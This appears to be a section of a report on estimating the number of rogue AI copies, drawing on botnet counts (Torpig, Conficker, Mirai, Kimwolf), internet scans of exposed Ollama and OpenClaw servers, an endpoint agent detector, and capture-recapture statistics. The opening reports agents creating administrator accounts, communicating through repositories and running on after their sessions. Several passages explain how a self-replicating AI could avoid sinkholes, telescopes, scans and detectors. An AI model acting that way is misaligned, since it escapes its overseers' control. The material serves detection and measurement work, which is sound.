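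An agent's activity could continue after its transcript ended. One message appeared on the board about three and a half hours after its author's transcript broke off. A background program that the agent had started was still running, and Wijk and colleagues think the agent probably was too.

On 20 July responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used to communicate. OpenAI believed it had shut down all work with the research model's family by 23 July. It later found another version of the model with a small amount of traffic, and shut that down on 29 July. OpenAI missed this version for six days even though it owned the machines, knew which model it was looking for and could switch off whatever it found.

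## Botnets counted from captured control servers: Torpig to Kimwolf

OpenAI could search its own records, but people who count a botnet don't own the infected machines and usually don't know where they are. The best counts come from taking over the control servers that the machines report to.

A botnet's hijacked computers, called bots, take orders from a criminal, the botmaster. Home routers block most incoming connections, so the botmaster cannot easily contact the bots. Instead, each bot periodically connects to a command-and-control server to upload whatever it has stolen and collect new orders. Bots usually find this server by looking up a domain name, because the botmaster can point the name at a new server when the old one goes offline. Defenders who gain control of the name can point it at their own server, called a sinkhole, whose log records the infected machines that connect.

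### Ten days in control of Torpig

Torpig stole bank passwords and credit card numbers from Windows computers. Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Barbara, took over the botnet, as they describe in *Your Botnet is My Botnet* (2009).

The researchers first took the software apart to see how it found its server. Each week, every bot calculated a new domain name from the date and tried it with the endings .com, .net and .biz in turn. If none of these worked, it tried a name calculated for that day, and then a few fixed names. All the bots calculated the same names, so anyone who knew the method could work out which domains they would contact in future weeks. The criminals had not registered all the names in advance, and the researchers bought the .com and .net names for the three weeks starting on 25 January 2009.

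The researchers' server also had to send a valid reply, because a bot that received none would have moved on to the .biz domain, which the criminals owned. The server answered every request with the short acknowledgement that Torpig's real server used, and sent no commands. The bots contacted it every 20 minutes, and it logged each request.

The first 359 machines connected almost a week early, probably because their clocks were wrong. On 31 January an abuse complaint led to the suspension of the researchers' .com domain, and the count continued only through their spare .net domain. It ended four days later, when the criminals, who still controlled the program that had installed Torpig, Mebroot, used it to send out a new version of Torpig that calculated different domain names.

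### Why addresses are a poor count of machines

In those ten days, 1,247,642 internet addresses contacted the sinkhole. The number of infected machines was about 182,800.

Stone-Gross and colleagues could tell the difference because every Torpig bot sent an identifier, which it normally calculated from the model and serial number of the computer's hard disk. An infected machine kept the same identifier when its address changed. The log contained 180,835 identifiers. To check that no two machines shared one, the researchers compared the other details in each call, such as the Windows version and language setting. The details did not match in 2,079 cases, so the researchers counted distinct combinations of identifier and details, which gave 182,914. They then removed 114 machines that probably belonged to other researchers or curious outsiders. Forty of these had the identifiers of standard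 virtual machines, which researchers use to study malware, and 74 had sent requests that a real bot could not send.

The count of addresses was nearly seven times too high because many internet providers lend each customer an address for a while and then replace it. This is address churn. One infected machine had 694 addresses in ten days, or a new one about every 20 minutes, which means it changed address almost every time it called. The amount of churn varies a great deal between countries:

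| Country | Addresses | Machines | Addresses per machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 158,209 | 54,627 | 2.90 |
| Italy | 383,077 | 46,508 | 8.24 |
| Germany | 325,816 | 24,413 | 13.35 |
| Netherlands | 4,073 | 2,331 | 1.75 |
| All countries | 1,247,642 | 182,800 | 6.83 |

Germany had fewer than half as many infections as the United States, but counting IP addresses made it look as if it had twice as many. Dividing by a standard factor would not correct such a count, because the right factor depends on which internet providers the victims use.

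Shared addresses cause the opposite error. A router typically gives every machine in a home or office the same public address, so ten infected machines can look like one. About 79% of the Torpig machines were behind a router or something similar. Among these, the researchers found 9,336 bots that shared 2,753 addresses, so counting addresses would have missed about 70% of those bots.

The longer addresses are counted, the more they overstate the number of bots. New addresses kept arriving at a steady 4,690 an hour throughout the ten days, while more than three-quarters of the new machines appeared in the first 48 hours. Over a single hour, though, the number of addresses and the number of identifiers differed by only 1.3%, because each bot called about three times an hour and few changed address in between. Hourly address counts are therefore a reasonable substitute when bots send no identifier,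 but they measure how many bots were active in that hour, whereas the 182,800 covers all ten days.

### Footprint and live population

Rajab, Zarfoss and colleagues (2007), in *My Botnet is Bigger than Yours (Maybe, Better than Yours)*, attribute much of the confusion over botnet sizes to the different meanings of "size". They distinguish a botnet's footprint (all the machines it has ever infected) from its live population (the machines connected to its control server at the same time). The botnets they tracked could have footprints of over 100,000 machines, but their live populations were normally a few thousand.

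Torpig's live population was about 49,000, or 27% of the footprint of 182,800 that the sinkhole recorded. It peaked at 9 a.m. Pacific time, when the most computers were switched on in Europe and the United States, and was lowest twelve hours later. The researchers also estimated about 49,000 new infections during the ten days. The footprint can only grow, even if owners clean machines as fast as the botnet infects new ones. The recorded footprint also covers only those ten days, because the log could not include machines cleaned before it began. A report that a rogue AI "has infected" two million machines could mean either its footprint or its live population.

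Counting identifiers can overstate the number of infected machines. Many of the botnets that Rajab and colleagues tracked used chat channels for control, and each bot had a user name. Counting names gave sizes of more than 450,000, while counting addresses gave about 100,000. One reason for the gap is cloning, in which a botmaster orders bots to make copies of themselves that join another channel. A machine with six clones is like the rented server that runs six instances of a model. Torpig's identifier came from the disk, so counting identifiers gave the number of hosts, whereas counting names generated separately by each running process gives something closer to the number of instances.

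### Researchers who were counted as bots

The Storm botnet was a peer-to-peer network with no central server to capture. Each bot kept a list of others and passed messages along. Researchers counted such botnets with a crawler, a program that asks every bot it knows for its list of neighbours, contacts those neighbours, and repeats until it finds no new ones.

*The Heisenbot Uncertainty Problem* (Kanich, Levchenko and colleagues, 2008) reports that on a typical day that year, a simple crawler would have found over 900,000 identifiers and over 300,000 addresses in the Storm botnet, though the real number of bots was probably under 40,000. Much of the excess came from other people who were studying or attacking Storm. The team listed seven such groups in the network on one day in April. One in Germany was flooding it with thousands of invented addresses, and one on the US East Coast was using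 257 identifiers from a single address. The team's own crawler used a new random identifier for every message, so over time a careless observer would have counted it as millions of bots.

Kanich and colleagues could recognise the impostors because a programming mistake limited Storm to 32,767 identifiers, when it was meant to choose from a far larger range. Several bots could share an identifier, so identifiers were useless for counting bots, but any machine with an identifier outside the set was not a real bot. The team had also written general rules for discarding suspicious machines, such as those that never replied or that announced too many new neighbours. These rules gave almost the same total as the identifier check, which is good evidence that they worked, but few investigators will have such a convenient way to test their own rules.

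Legitimate software also made bots harder to count. Until October 2007, Storm shared its network with ordinary file-sharing programs. In one day's data, about 35% of the machines were infected with Storm, but one method of distinguishing them from the others labelled 94% of the machines as Storm, and another found only one bot.

The crawler also missed bots behind routers that blocked its messages. The team changed the crawler to reply to bots that contacted it and to pick identifiers in busy parts of the network. Within two days, the number of active bots it found rose from 22,833 to 37,472. At least part of this 64% increase presumably came from the changes to the crawler rather than growth in the botnet.

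Discarding impostors could also remove real bots from the count. A botmaster could make some bots behave oddly so that researchers would mistake them for other researchers' probes. Rogue AIs that knew how investigators filtered their data could avoid being counted in the same way.

### Conficker after its operators had gone

Conficker, a worm that spread between Windows computers from November 2008, is the best evidence on what happens to infected machines once nobody controls them. Each bot tried 250 new domain names a day. From early 2009 the Conficker Working Group, an alliance of companies and researchers, registered or blocked these names before the criminals could use them. The group made small mistakes twice in March 2009, which let the criminals update part of the botnet to a version that generated 50,000 names a day. Stone-Gross and colleagues calculated that buying all of those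 at market prices would have cost at least $91 million a year, so the defence depended on cooperation from the organisations that run the domain system.

The defenders largely succeeded, and the criminals abandoned Conficker. Six years later, nearly a million machines were still infected. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) studied the sinkhole's logs from February 2009 to September 2014. Conficker sent no identifier, and the logs contained about 178 million different addresses a year, so the paper used the average number of addresses per hour to estimate infections. This misses machines that are switched off, but that matters little for comparing how fast countries cleaned up.

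In the median country the number of infections fell by 0.9% a week once it had peaked:

1 − e^(−0.009 × 52) ≈ 0.37

The median rate of decline was 37% a year, with a range from about 23% in the slowest countries to more than 50% in the fastest. At the median rate, a million infections would take nearly 30 years to fall to one. The rate might not stay constant for that long, but it had been fairly steady for years in most countries.

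Asghari and colleagues found that Conficker infections did not fall noticeably faster in countries with national clean-up centres than in other countries. Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, had set up these schemes, in which internet providers told customers about infections and helped to remove them. Providers may have ignored Conficker because it no longer had an operator. Two North American providers that did warn their customers said that some repeatedly ignored the warnings and others soon caught the worm again.

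Other national differences predicted how bad the infection got. Countries with a lot of unlicensed software had peaks about 5.5 times as high as those with little, and countries with poorly developed information technology had peaks about 2.2 times as high as well-developed ones, after allowing for how many people used vulnerable versions of Windows. Together the two factors explained 78% of the variation in peak height. The paper concludes that they also influenced cleanup, but this analysis covers only the peak. The researchers found little that predicted the speed of cleanup. Cleanup speed was only weakly related to how quickly people replaced Windows XP and Vista, and in many countries Conficker disappeared more slowly than those systems did.

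The logs also show that a count can fall without any cleanup, which is a problem for anyone waiting for it to reach zero. The count dropped suddenly for periods of a few hours to several weeks, mostly because parts of the sinkhole were offline. Infections in China appeared to collapse in late 2010, perhaps because machines had moved to a newer kind of internet address that the sinkhole could not detect. Asghari and colleagues left out Malaysia, where a national filter was probably blocking calls to the sinkhole.

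### Current counts of infected TV boxes

Today's largest botnets consist mainly of cheap Android TV boxes, the kind of hardware on which Anthropic's researchers ran a small model. Published sizes for these botnets vary widely, partly because people define a botnet's boundary differently.

In a July 2025 lawsuit, Google put BADBOX 2.0, which often comes preinstalled on TV boxes, at over ten million devices, according to *Who Operates the Badbox 2.0 Botnet?* (Krebs on Security, 2026). Google has given two figures for XCPE, the botnet behind the TV-box backdoor that Tom's Hardware reported. More than 1.3 million boxes contained the manufacturer's backdoor, as Krebs on Security reported in *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026). But the criminals who paid to install software through the backdoor also spread that software in other ways, and Google expected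 the takedown to cut off at least ten million more devices. XCPE therefore has more than 1.3 million members if only boxes with the backdoor count, and over 11 million if those other devices are included. Ben Brundage, founder of the security company Synthient, called the lower figure "highly conservative".

Kimwolf, which appeared in 2025, shows how much counts can vary even when people agree on the malware. The Chinese security company XLab captured one of Kimwolf's control domains at the start of December 2025. Several of the figures below come from XLab's *Kimwolf Exposed*, and the weekly count of addresses comes from Cybersecurity Help's *Kimwolf Android botnet infects over 2M devices via residential proxies*.

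| What was counted | Number | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses that called XLab's sinkhole | 1.36, 1.83 and 1.5 million | 3, 4 and 5 December |
| Different addresses over those days | 2.7 million | Three days |
| Addresses after the operators changed servers | About 200,000 | A day, later in December |
| Addresses that other researchers saw | About 12 million | A week |
| XLab's estimate of devices | Over 1.8 million | December |
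| Synthient's estimate of devices | Over 2 million | Early January 2026 |

XLab acknowledges that the 2.7 million addresses it counted do not equal the number of devices. It bases its estimate of 1.83 million on the busiest day, when other people had taken down some of Kimwolf's usual servers and bots that could not reach them tried XLab's instead. XLab considers this estimate cautious because it controlled only some of the servers, different versions of Kimwolf contacted different servers, and devices in different time zones were not all on at the same time.

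These are good reasons to think that XLab missed some devices, but address churn would inflate a count taken over a day. For Torpig, the daily counts of addresses and identifiers differed by 36.5%. A correction of that size would reduce 1.83 million to 1.2 or 1.3 million. Counting boxes that share a home router separately would raise the number again. "Over 1.8 million" may well be right, but only if the missed devices outnumber the double-counted ones, and XLab could not measure either.

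Synthient's estimate is similar to XLab's, but the two companies may have counted partly different machines. *The Kimwolf Botnet is Stalking Your Local Network* (Krebs on Security, 2026) reports that Vietnam heads Synthient's list of the most affected countries, which also includes Russia. Neither country is in XLab's top 15. If each company saw mainly a different part of the botnet, the total could be well above two million. The lists might also differ because the botnet moved to other machines between the two counts. After one takedown, Brundage saw it grow from almost nothing to two million devices in a couple of days by breaking into home networks through a commercial service that rents out people's internet connections.

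Adding Kimwolf's total to BADBOX 2.0's would also be a mistake, because some boxes may belong to both botnets and would be counted twice. A source told Krebs on Security that one of Kimwolf's operators had access to BADBOX 2.0's control panel and could install Kimwolf directly on BADBOX 2.0's boxes.

Publicity also affects the numbers. eWeek reported in 2011 that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, considered many estimates of botnet size inaccurate because people had so much incentive to exaggerate. Several groups ran sinkholes for Flashback, a botnet of Macs, and got widely different counts. A researcher quoted by Network Computing wanted them to agree on a standard method. A standard method would be even more necessary for counting rogue AI, since developers would have reasons to prefer a low number and security companies a high one.

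### When there is no server to capture

Botmasters have adapted to sinkholes. In December 2025, after at least three takedowns of Kimwolf's domains, its operators began storing its server's address in a record on Ethereum, a public blockchain. No domain registrar can hand that record over to defenders. Defenders can read the record and try to get the server shut down, but the operators then change the record and the bots find the next server. Bada (2026) reports in *Boîtiers Android TV* that authorities seized Kimwolf's infrastructure in March 2026, but that a version using Ethereum had already been running since February.

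Peer-to-peer control can protect a botnet for even longer. Kapko (2026), in *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*, attributes Sality's 23-year survival to its peer-to-peer design. A sinkhole operation ended the botnet of over 15,000 machines in September 2026, according to Markovic (2026), in *Global sinkhole operation ends Sality botnet’s 23-year run*.

All of these counts depended on the bots contacting something that defenders could capture or imitate, whether a domain name or another bot. Some kinds of rogue AI would also make contacts that defenders could log. For example, defenders who took over one of the Toronto worm's GPU machines could log every infected machine that sent it queries. Agents that coordinated through a message board would be visible to whoever ran the board.

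A botmaster makes bots contact a server so that he can collect the passwords they steal. An AI system that carries its own weights and makes its own plans doesn't need a server for this or for instructions. In Palisade's experiment, each copy attacked the next machine without waiting for orders. If copies like these never contacted a server or each other, a sinkhole would record no calls, however many were running.

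## Mirai and exposed AI servers, counted by listening and scanning

Researchers may still be able to detect infected machines that never contact a sinkhole. When these machines search for others to infect, some of their attempts reach internet addresses that nobody uses, and researchers can count the machines by listening at those addresses. Researchers can also scan, which means contacting every internet address themselves and recording what responds.

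### Listening on unused addresses

IPv4, the older of the internet's two addressing systems, has about 4.3 billion addresses. A network telescope is a block of these addresses with no computers behind them. Nobody has a good reason to contact them, so the traffic they receive comes mainly from attacks and random scanning, with some from mistakes.

Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2004), in *Network Telescopes*, calculated how likely a telescope is to record a given infected host. If the telescope covers a fraction f of the address space and the host sends n probes to addresses chosen at random, the chance that at least one probe arrives is 1 − (1 − f)^n. A very large telescope might cover 1/256 of IPv4. A host that sends 10 probes a second sends 600 in a minute:

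1 − (255/256)^600 ≈ 0.90

A host that sends one probe an hour sends only 24 in a day:

1 − (255/256)^24 ≈ 0.09

So the telescope would record nine out of ten fast scanners within a minute, but only one in ten slow ones in a day. Over a month, it would record 94% of the slow ones, if they kept scanning that long.

A telescope with 65,536 addresses would need five and a half hours to record 95% of hosts that send 10 probes a second, while one with a single address would need over 40 years. Telescopes are getting smaller as unused addresses become scarce, and *Through a Smaller Lens*, by Degen, Kempen and colleagues, examines the effects.

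The formula also assumes that hosts choose their targets at random. A replicator that needs GPUs would have good reason to use a list instead, because few machines have suitable GPUs and commercial search engines for internet-connected machines could supply addresses. If it never contacted an unused address, the telescope would record nothing, however many copies existed.

### Mirai

Mirai was much easier to record, because it scanned at random and did not hide its activity. In late 2016 it infected hundreds of thousands of cameras, video recorders and home routers by trying common factory passwords, and its operators used them to flood websites with traffic.

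Counting infected hosts from the probes that reach a telescope requires knowing how fast each host scans. Moore and colleagues show that the number of probes gives only the number of hosts multiplied by the rate at which each one scans, so 30,000 hosts produce the same traffic as 300,000 that scan a tenth as fast. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors attacks, used a scanning rate from its own tests to make a rough estimate for Mirai. An average address was receiving a Mirai probe every ten minutes, and an infected device could scan about 200 addresses a second, which implied about 30,000 devices.

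That was probably far too low. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, found that most infected devices scanned at less than 250 bytes a second. A probe is at least 40 bytes, so these devices sent at most about six probes a second.

Antonakakis and colleagues counted hosts instead of probes, using a network telescope with 4.7 million addresses, or about 1/900 of IPv4. They first had to separate Mirai from other scanning traffic. The packet that opens a connection contains a sequence number, which is normally random, but Mirai set it to the target's address. In seven months of traffic, they would have expected about 86 packets to match this pattern by chance, but they found 116.2 billion, from 55.4 million addresses.

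Most of those addresses belonged to devices already counted under another address, a problem that also inflated the count for Torpig. The researchers therefore counted the addresses that were actively scanning at the start of each hour. By this measure, Mirai had 200,000–300,000 infected devices in September 2016 and peaked at 600,000 at the end of November, after a new variant began to exploit a flaw in home routers. The 55.4 million addresses were more than 90 times that peak. By late February 2017, the number of infected devices had fallen to about 100,000.

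The hourly count included only hosts that scanned at an estimated five probes a second or more, and dropped any that had been silent for 20 minutes. A host scanning at that minimum rate would have a 99.9% chance of reaching the telescope within 20 minutes, so the count should have missed few fast scanners. The count would leave out a host that deliberately scanned slowly.

Mirai also had a built-in list of 340.2 million addresses to avoid, about 8% of IPv4, which included blocks belonging to the US Department of Defense. This slightly helped the researchers, because some probes that would have gone to those addresses went to the telescope instead. But if Mirai's author had put the telescope on the list, the count would have been zero. The list was easy to edit, and the operators of one variant removed the Defense Department's blocks from it.

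The researchers used three other kinds of evidence to work out what they were counting. One was honeypots, which are decoy machines set up to attract attacks. Theirs imitated badly secured devices, saved any program that an attacker tried to install, and blocked attempts to attack anyone else. They logged 80,000 connection attempts from 54,000 addresses in about four months. These counts reveal little about the size of the botnet, but the researchers used the saved programs, along with samples from other collections, to identify 33 groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure with each other. "Mirai" was therefore probably several rival botnets, and the 600,000 was their combined size.

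A honeypot could also capture a self-replicating rogue AI, so that researchers could look for a fingerprint in its traffic. A fingerprint would be harder to find if the AI rewrote its own code, as the Toronto worm sometimes did, or used the same scanning tools as everyone else.

Records from Mirai's victims provided a check on the telescope. Of 12,847 addresses that took part in an attack on the website Krebs on Security, 96.4% had also scanned the telescope with Mirai's fingerprint. For a later attack on Dyn, which ran part of the internet's domain name system, the figure was 70.8% of 107,464 addresses. If all the attackers were Mirai devices, these percentages would estimate the share of Mirai devices that the telescope detected. But some of the Dyn attackers may have belonged to other botnets, which would make that estimate too low. Changing addresses could also have created false matches,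 which would make the estimates too high.

The third source was Censys, a company that regularly scans the internet and records how machines respond. The researchers used its data to find out what kinds of device Mirai had infected, but could identify a type, model or maker in only 31.5% of the responses. Mirai closed some of the services that Censys scans for as soon as it took over a device, which made infected devices harder to find by scanning.

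### Scanning every address

Scanning all of IPv4 used to take months or a large cluster of machines. *ZMap* (Durumeric, Wustrow and Halderman, 2013) introduced a program that made it routine. In a talk at the hacker conference 30C3 (2013), Halderman described scanning all of IPv4 in under 45 minutes from a single machine.

ZMap is fast because it does not keep track of its probes. It sends a packet to each address in a scrambled order, which spreads the load across networks, and immediately moves on. Each packet contains a check value calculated partly from the target's address. A machine that answers sends back a version of that value, so ZMap can recognise a genuine reply without storing anything. Mirai's scanner used a cruder version of this method, which produced its fingerprint. *Ten Years of ZMap* (Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers have used the program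 in hundreds of papers.

A reply shows only that something is listening at that address on that port, the number that distinguishes one service on a machine from another. To identify it, the scanner has to send a second request using the protocol of the service it expects. Scanning all 65,536 ports at ZMap's speed from one machine would take more than five years. Most censuses therefore check only one or a few ports, and can miss a service whose owner has moved it to an unusual port.

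Many machines cannot be found by scanning. Heidemann, Pradkin and colleagues point out in *Census and Survey of the Visible Internet (extended)* (2008) that many hosts are behind firewalls or in private address space. Home routers block a scan's probes, so it would find neither an infected TV box nor a model on the computer that runs the lights.

IPv6, the newer addressing system, has too many addresses to scan in full. A single home network typically gets 2^64 of them, and trying them all at ZMap's speed would take about 400,000 years. Researchers can scan lists of known IPv6 addresses, but a hidden machine is unlikely to be on one.

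### Exposed AI servers

People have used scanning to count AI servers. Ollama is a free program for running open-weight models on one's own hardware. By default it accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but changing one setting lets anyone on the internet use it without a password.

SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint study with Censys, found 175,108 exposed Ollama hosts in 130 countries over 293 days. Of these, 36% appeared in only one observation. About 23,000 hosts, 13% of the total, accounted for nearly 76% of all observations.

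In a second census, *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned Ollama's usual port across IPv4 every day for a year, except for three days when the collection failed. They found 152,137 addresses in total, but only 16,059 on the last day, in February 2026. Half of the addresses appeared on five days or fewer, and about 6% of the population changed every day. The headline figure of 175,000 counts all the addresses seen over time, and the number live at once was probably about a tenth of that.

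SentinelLABS found 56% of hosts on the networks of telephone and internet providers, whereas the five networks with the most observations in the study by Xu and colleagues all belonged to cloud or hosting companies. This may be partly because SentinelLABS counted each host once, while Xu and colleagues gave more weight to addresses that stayed online longer. SentinelLABS could count a home server whose address changes every week as dozens of hosts in a year, but the server would add only one observation a day to the weighted count.

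Some of the servers may be decoys. In the last five months of the census, one of the three most common versions of Ollama was 0.1.33, released in 2024. It was the last version before the fix for a serious security flaw. Researchers who wanted to attract attackers might well choose that version, but someone who copied an old tutorial might also install it.

The scans provide more evidence of what the servers could do than of what people used them for. SentinelLABS found that more than 48% of hosts advertised tool calling, which lets a model run code or operate other software. At least 201 used standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safety restrictions. Models with 8 to 14 billion parameters were the most common, and smaller ones were nearly as common. The smallest model that copied itself in Palisade's experiments had 27 billion.

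Counts of exposed agents are newer and less consistent. OpenClaw is a personal assistant that can act on its user's email, calendar and other accounts. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports that the number of exposed instances rose in less than a week from about 1,000 to 21,639 on 31 January 2026. Constantinescu's *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (2026) reports that less than two weeks later, another company, SecurityScorecard, had found more than 135,000. Censys confirmed 63,070 live instances on 31 March, according to CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026).

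OpenClaw was spreading very quickly, so the first two counts could both be right. But the January search also shows how easily such a count can miss instances. Censys found instances by the title of their control page, and the project had used three names within a week. The search covered only the first two, Clawdbot and Moltbot, so it would have missed any page that already had OpenClaw in its title. It also missed an unknown number of instances whose owners connected through a private tunnel.

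The total also depends on whether a scan counts servers or addresses. MCP servers give agents access to tools and data. In May 2026 Censys found 12,520 exposed MCP servers at 8,758 addresses, according to Backlist's *Censys found 12,520 exposed MCP servers* (2026). Counting addresses would have given a total 30% lower.

A scan does not show who permitted a system to run or who controls it, so none of these figures is a count of rogue AI. Most exposed Ollama servers presumably belong to people who installed them on purpose and were careless with a setting. A rogue copy on a rented server could look identical in a scan, including the model's name and version. An investigator could ask the owners, but SentinelLABS could not classify the networks of 16–19% of hosts, and even a known network may not lead to a person.

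A rogue agent could also use the model on a legitimate server. Anyone can send requests to an exposed Ollama server, so the agent could run elsewhere without copying any weights. The server's owner would have installed and authorized the model but would not know who was using it. A rogue copy that carried its own weights would not need to accept requests from the internet, so it could leave Ollama on its default setting, and no scan would find it.

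### Looking inside a company's own machines

A company can avoid many of these problems by looking inside its own computers. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested this in November on a Windows laptop, looking for agents that employees install without approval. Most of these agents would not be rogue, because the employee controls them, but a search for rogue agents would need to find the same kinds of trace.

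An agent typically exchanges messages with an AI service and runs commands in between, but ordinary software can behave the same way with other services. Canale and Soulis showed this with "behavioural twins", which were scripts that imitated agents but connected to ordinary web services instead of AI services. The twins made the same connections and ran the same commands as agents, so a rule based only on those features could not tell them apart.

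Their own program, Agent Detector, also checks whether the service at the other end is a known AI provider and looks for AI software in the machine's settings and installation records. They ran it five times against 12 simulated agents and nine harmless programs, three of which were twins. The table counts an agent or program as flagged if Agent Detector flagged it in most of the runs.

| Method | Agents found (of 12) | Harmless programs flagged (of 9) |
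|---|---|---|
| Names of known AI programs | 0 | 0 |
| Scripting programs that connect to the web and run commands | 9 | 4 |
| Any program that connects to the web and runs commands | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

The test behind the last row favored the program, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge. They had corrected the program after earlier versions failed on some of the same cases, and they scanned each agent within seconds of starting it. The test also included only nine harmless programs. Even if these were a random sample, finding no false alarms among them would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 28%.

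Timing was a major weakness of Agent Detector, which identifies many AI services by looking up their names in Windows' temporary record of recently contacted sites. These entries expired within five minutes, even when the agent stayed connected. The program normally scans once an hour, so it would usually miss an agent that kept one such connection open.

It also had trouble with an agent that connected only from time to time. In 40 scans at random moments, it found that agent 15 times. If hourly scans did equally well and were independent, they would find it at least once in an eight-hour day with a probability of 98%:

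1 − (25/40)^8 ≈ 0.98

But scans are not independent when both the scans and the agent run on fixed schedules, as they did in the main test. There, a difference of about a second in when the last scan began determined whether the program found this agent. In five runs with administrator rights, the program missed it every time. Scanning at random times would prevent this.

Scanning more often would not remove the other blind spots. The program missed one agent that reached its model through an intermediary server not on the program's list of AI services, and another that ran in WSL 2, a Linux system inside Windows whose programs are hidden from the main system. A third agent ran for five seconds and finished before the scan, so only continuous monitoring could have caught it.

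A replicator that ran its own model would not need to contact an AI service, and that contact is Agent Detector's most useful clue. Agent Detector found a simulated agent that used a local model because the model was on Ollama's usual port, and it found another local model program by the name of one of its components. A replicator could change both the port and the name. Canale and Soulis designed Agent Detector for employees who are not trying to hide anything, and did not expect it to work against someone who controls the machine and is determined to evade it.

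## Victims of modern slavery in the UK, estimated from overlapping lists

A company can search its own machines for rogue AI, but nobody can search everywhere it might be. Statisticians face a similar problem when counting people hidden from the authorities, so they look at how often separate organisations come across the same people. If the organisations search independently and keep finding the same people, they have probably found most of them. If they rarely find the same people, there must be many more whom none of them has found. This method is called capture–recapture when it uses two searches, and multiple-systems estimation when it uses several existing lists.

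### Estimating a total from two lists

Suppose the police know of 200 victims in a city, a charity knows of 150, and 30 people are on both lists. The police then know 30 of the charity's 150 clients, or 20%. If they also know 20% of all victims, 200 people are a fifth of the total, and the city has 1,000 victims. In general, if the lists contain n1 and n2 people and m people are on both:

N ≈ n1 × n2 / m = 200 × 150 / 30 = 1,000

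The two lists contain 320 different people, so this leaves 680 whom neither organisation knows.

The result depends heavily on m. An overlap of 20 would give 1,500, an overlap of 40 would give 750, and with no overlap at all the formula breaks down. Because a shortfall in m raises the estimate by more than an equal excess lowers it, the formula comes out slightly too high on average. The statistician Douglas Chapman's correction adds one to each number and subtracts one at the end:

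(201 × 151) / 31 − 1 ≈ 978

Even if all the method's assumptions hold, the usual 95% range around this figure is about 700 to 1,260.

One assumption is that the population is closed, meaning nobody joins or leaves between the two searches. If people only join, the formula estimates the population at the later search, and if people only leave, it estimates the population at the earlier one. If both happen, the estimate is larger than the population at either search.

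Each person's records must also be matched correctly across the lists. If misspelt names hide six of the 30 matches, the estimate rises to 1,250. The lists must also be independent, so that being on one does not change a person's chance of being on the other. If the charity refers clients to the police and this doubles the overlap to 60, the estimate falls to 500.

Finally, everyone should be equally easy to find. Imagine that half of the 1,000 victims have a 30% chance of being on each list and the other half have a 2% chance. Each list would contain about 160 people, with about 45 on both, and the formula would give a total of about 570 victims. Most of the people it missed would be those with the 2% chance.

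Statisticians have long argued about these assumptions. Adolphe Quetelet wanted to use the method for censuses in the 1820s but gave it up after a critic questioned the assumptions, according to *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* (Binette and Steorts, 2021).

### From 2,744 known victims to 11,313

The UK's National Crime Agency (NCA) knew of 2,744 potential victims of human trafficking in 2013. They were "potential" victims because some had not been formally assessed. The count was certainly incomplete, since only 37 police forces and four non-governmental organisations (NGOs) had answered the agency's request for information. *Modern Slavery* (Silverman, 2014) used the overlaps between the agency's sources to estimate the total. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, where Silverman was chief scientific adviser, published his estimate of 10,000 to 13,000.

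He sorted the sources into five lists: local authorities, NGOs, the police together with the NCA, other government agencies, and the general public. His table gives the number of people in each of the 31 possible combinations of lists. Of the 2,744 people, 2,523 were on one list only, 214 were on two, six were on three and one was on four. The whole estimate of unseen victims therefore depends on the 221 people on more than one list.

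Applying the two-list formula to one pair at a time shows why Silverman needed something more elaborate.

| Lists | People on each | On both | Two-list estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local authorities, NGOs | 94 and 567 | 18 | 3,000 |
| Local authorities, police | 94 and 1,169 | 21 | 5,200 |
| NGOs, police | 567 and 1,169 | 68 | 9,700 |
| Police, government agencies | 1,169 and 807 | 81 | 11,600 |
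| NGOs, government agencies | 567 and 807 | 25 | 18,300 |
| General public, police | 336 and 1,169 | 11 | 35,700 |
| General public, NGOs | 336 and 567 | 1 | 190,500 |

These estimates cannot all be right, so at least some of the lists are not independent. Silverman suggests that local authorities refer victims to NGOs and the police or run joint operations with them, which would raise the overlap and make the estimate too low. Reports from the public often lack details, which makes them harder to match, and some NGOs are reluctant to share information with the government. Both would make the estimate too high.

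With more than two lists, a statistician can estimate some of these links from the data. Silverman used a log-linear model, in which the expected number of people in each combination is a product:

expected number = κ × (a factor for each list) × (a factor for each linked pair of lists)

Here κ is the expected number of people on no list. (Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, hence the name.) A pair's factor is above 1 if the two lists tend to share people and below 1 if they tend not to. For example, Silverman's factor for local authorities and NGOs was about 4.6.

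In the fitted model, κ is 8,569, the factor for the police is 0.1167 and the factor for government agencies is 0.0803. No factor links those two lists. The model therefore expects about 1,000 people on the police list alone (the data have 995), 688 on the government list alone (695), and this many on just those two:

8,569 × 0.1167 × 0.0803 ≈ 80

The data have 76. The same relationship can be used backwards to estimate the people on no list. If the police and government lists are independent among people whom no other list includes, the unseen number is roughly:

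995 × 695 / 76 ≈ 9,100

The model does this with all 31 counts at once, which yields an estimate of 8,569 victims who are on none of the lists. Adding the 2,744 known victims gives a total of 11,313, with a 95% confidence interval of 9,918 to 13,046.

Silverman started with a model that linked no pairs of lists. He then added links one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improved a standard score that rewards close fit and penalises complexity, until no link improved it further. After he dropped one link that was far from statistically significant, six of the ten possible links remained. Leaving out the public's reports hardly changed the estimate. He called the findings tentative and warned that unrecognised matches between lists might have made the total slightly too high.

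### Other answers from the same data

Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues (2019), in *On the unreliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, reanalysed the five lists and concluded that the method was unsuitable for estimating slavery. They objected to how Silverman had chosen the links. He used the data to choose a model, then calculated the interval as if he had known beforehand that the model was right.

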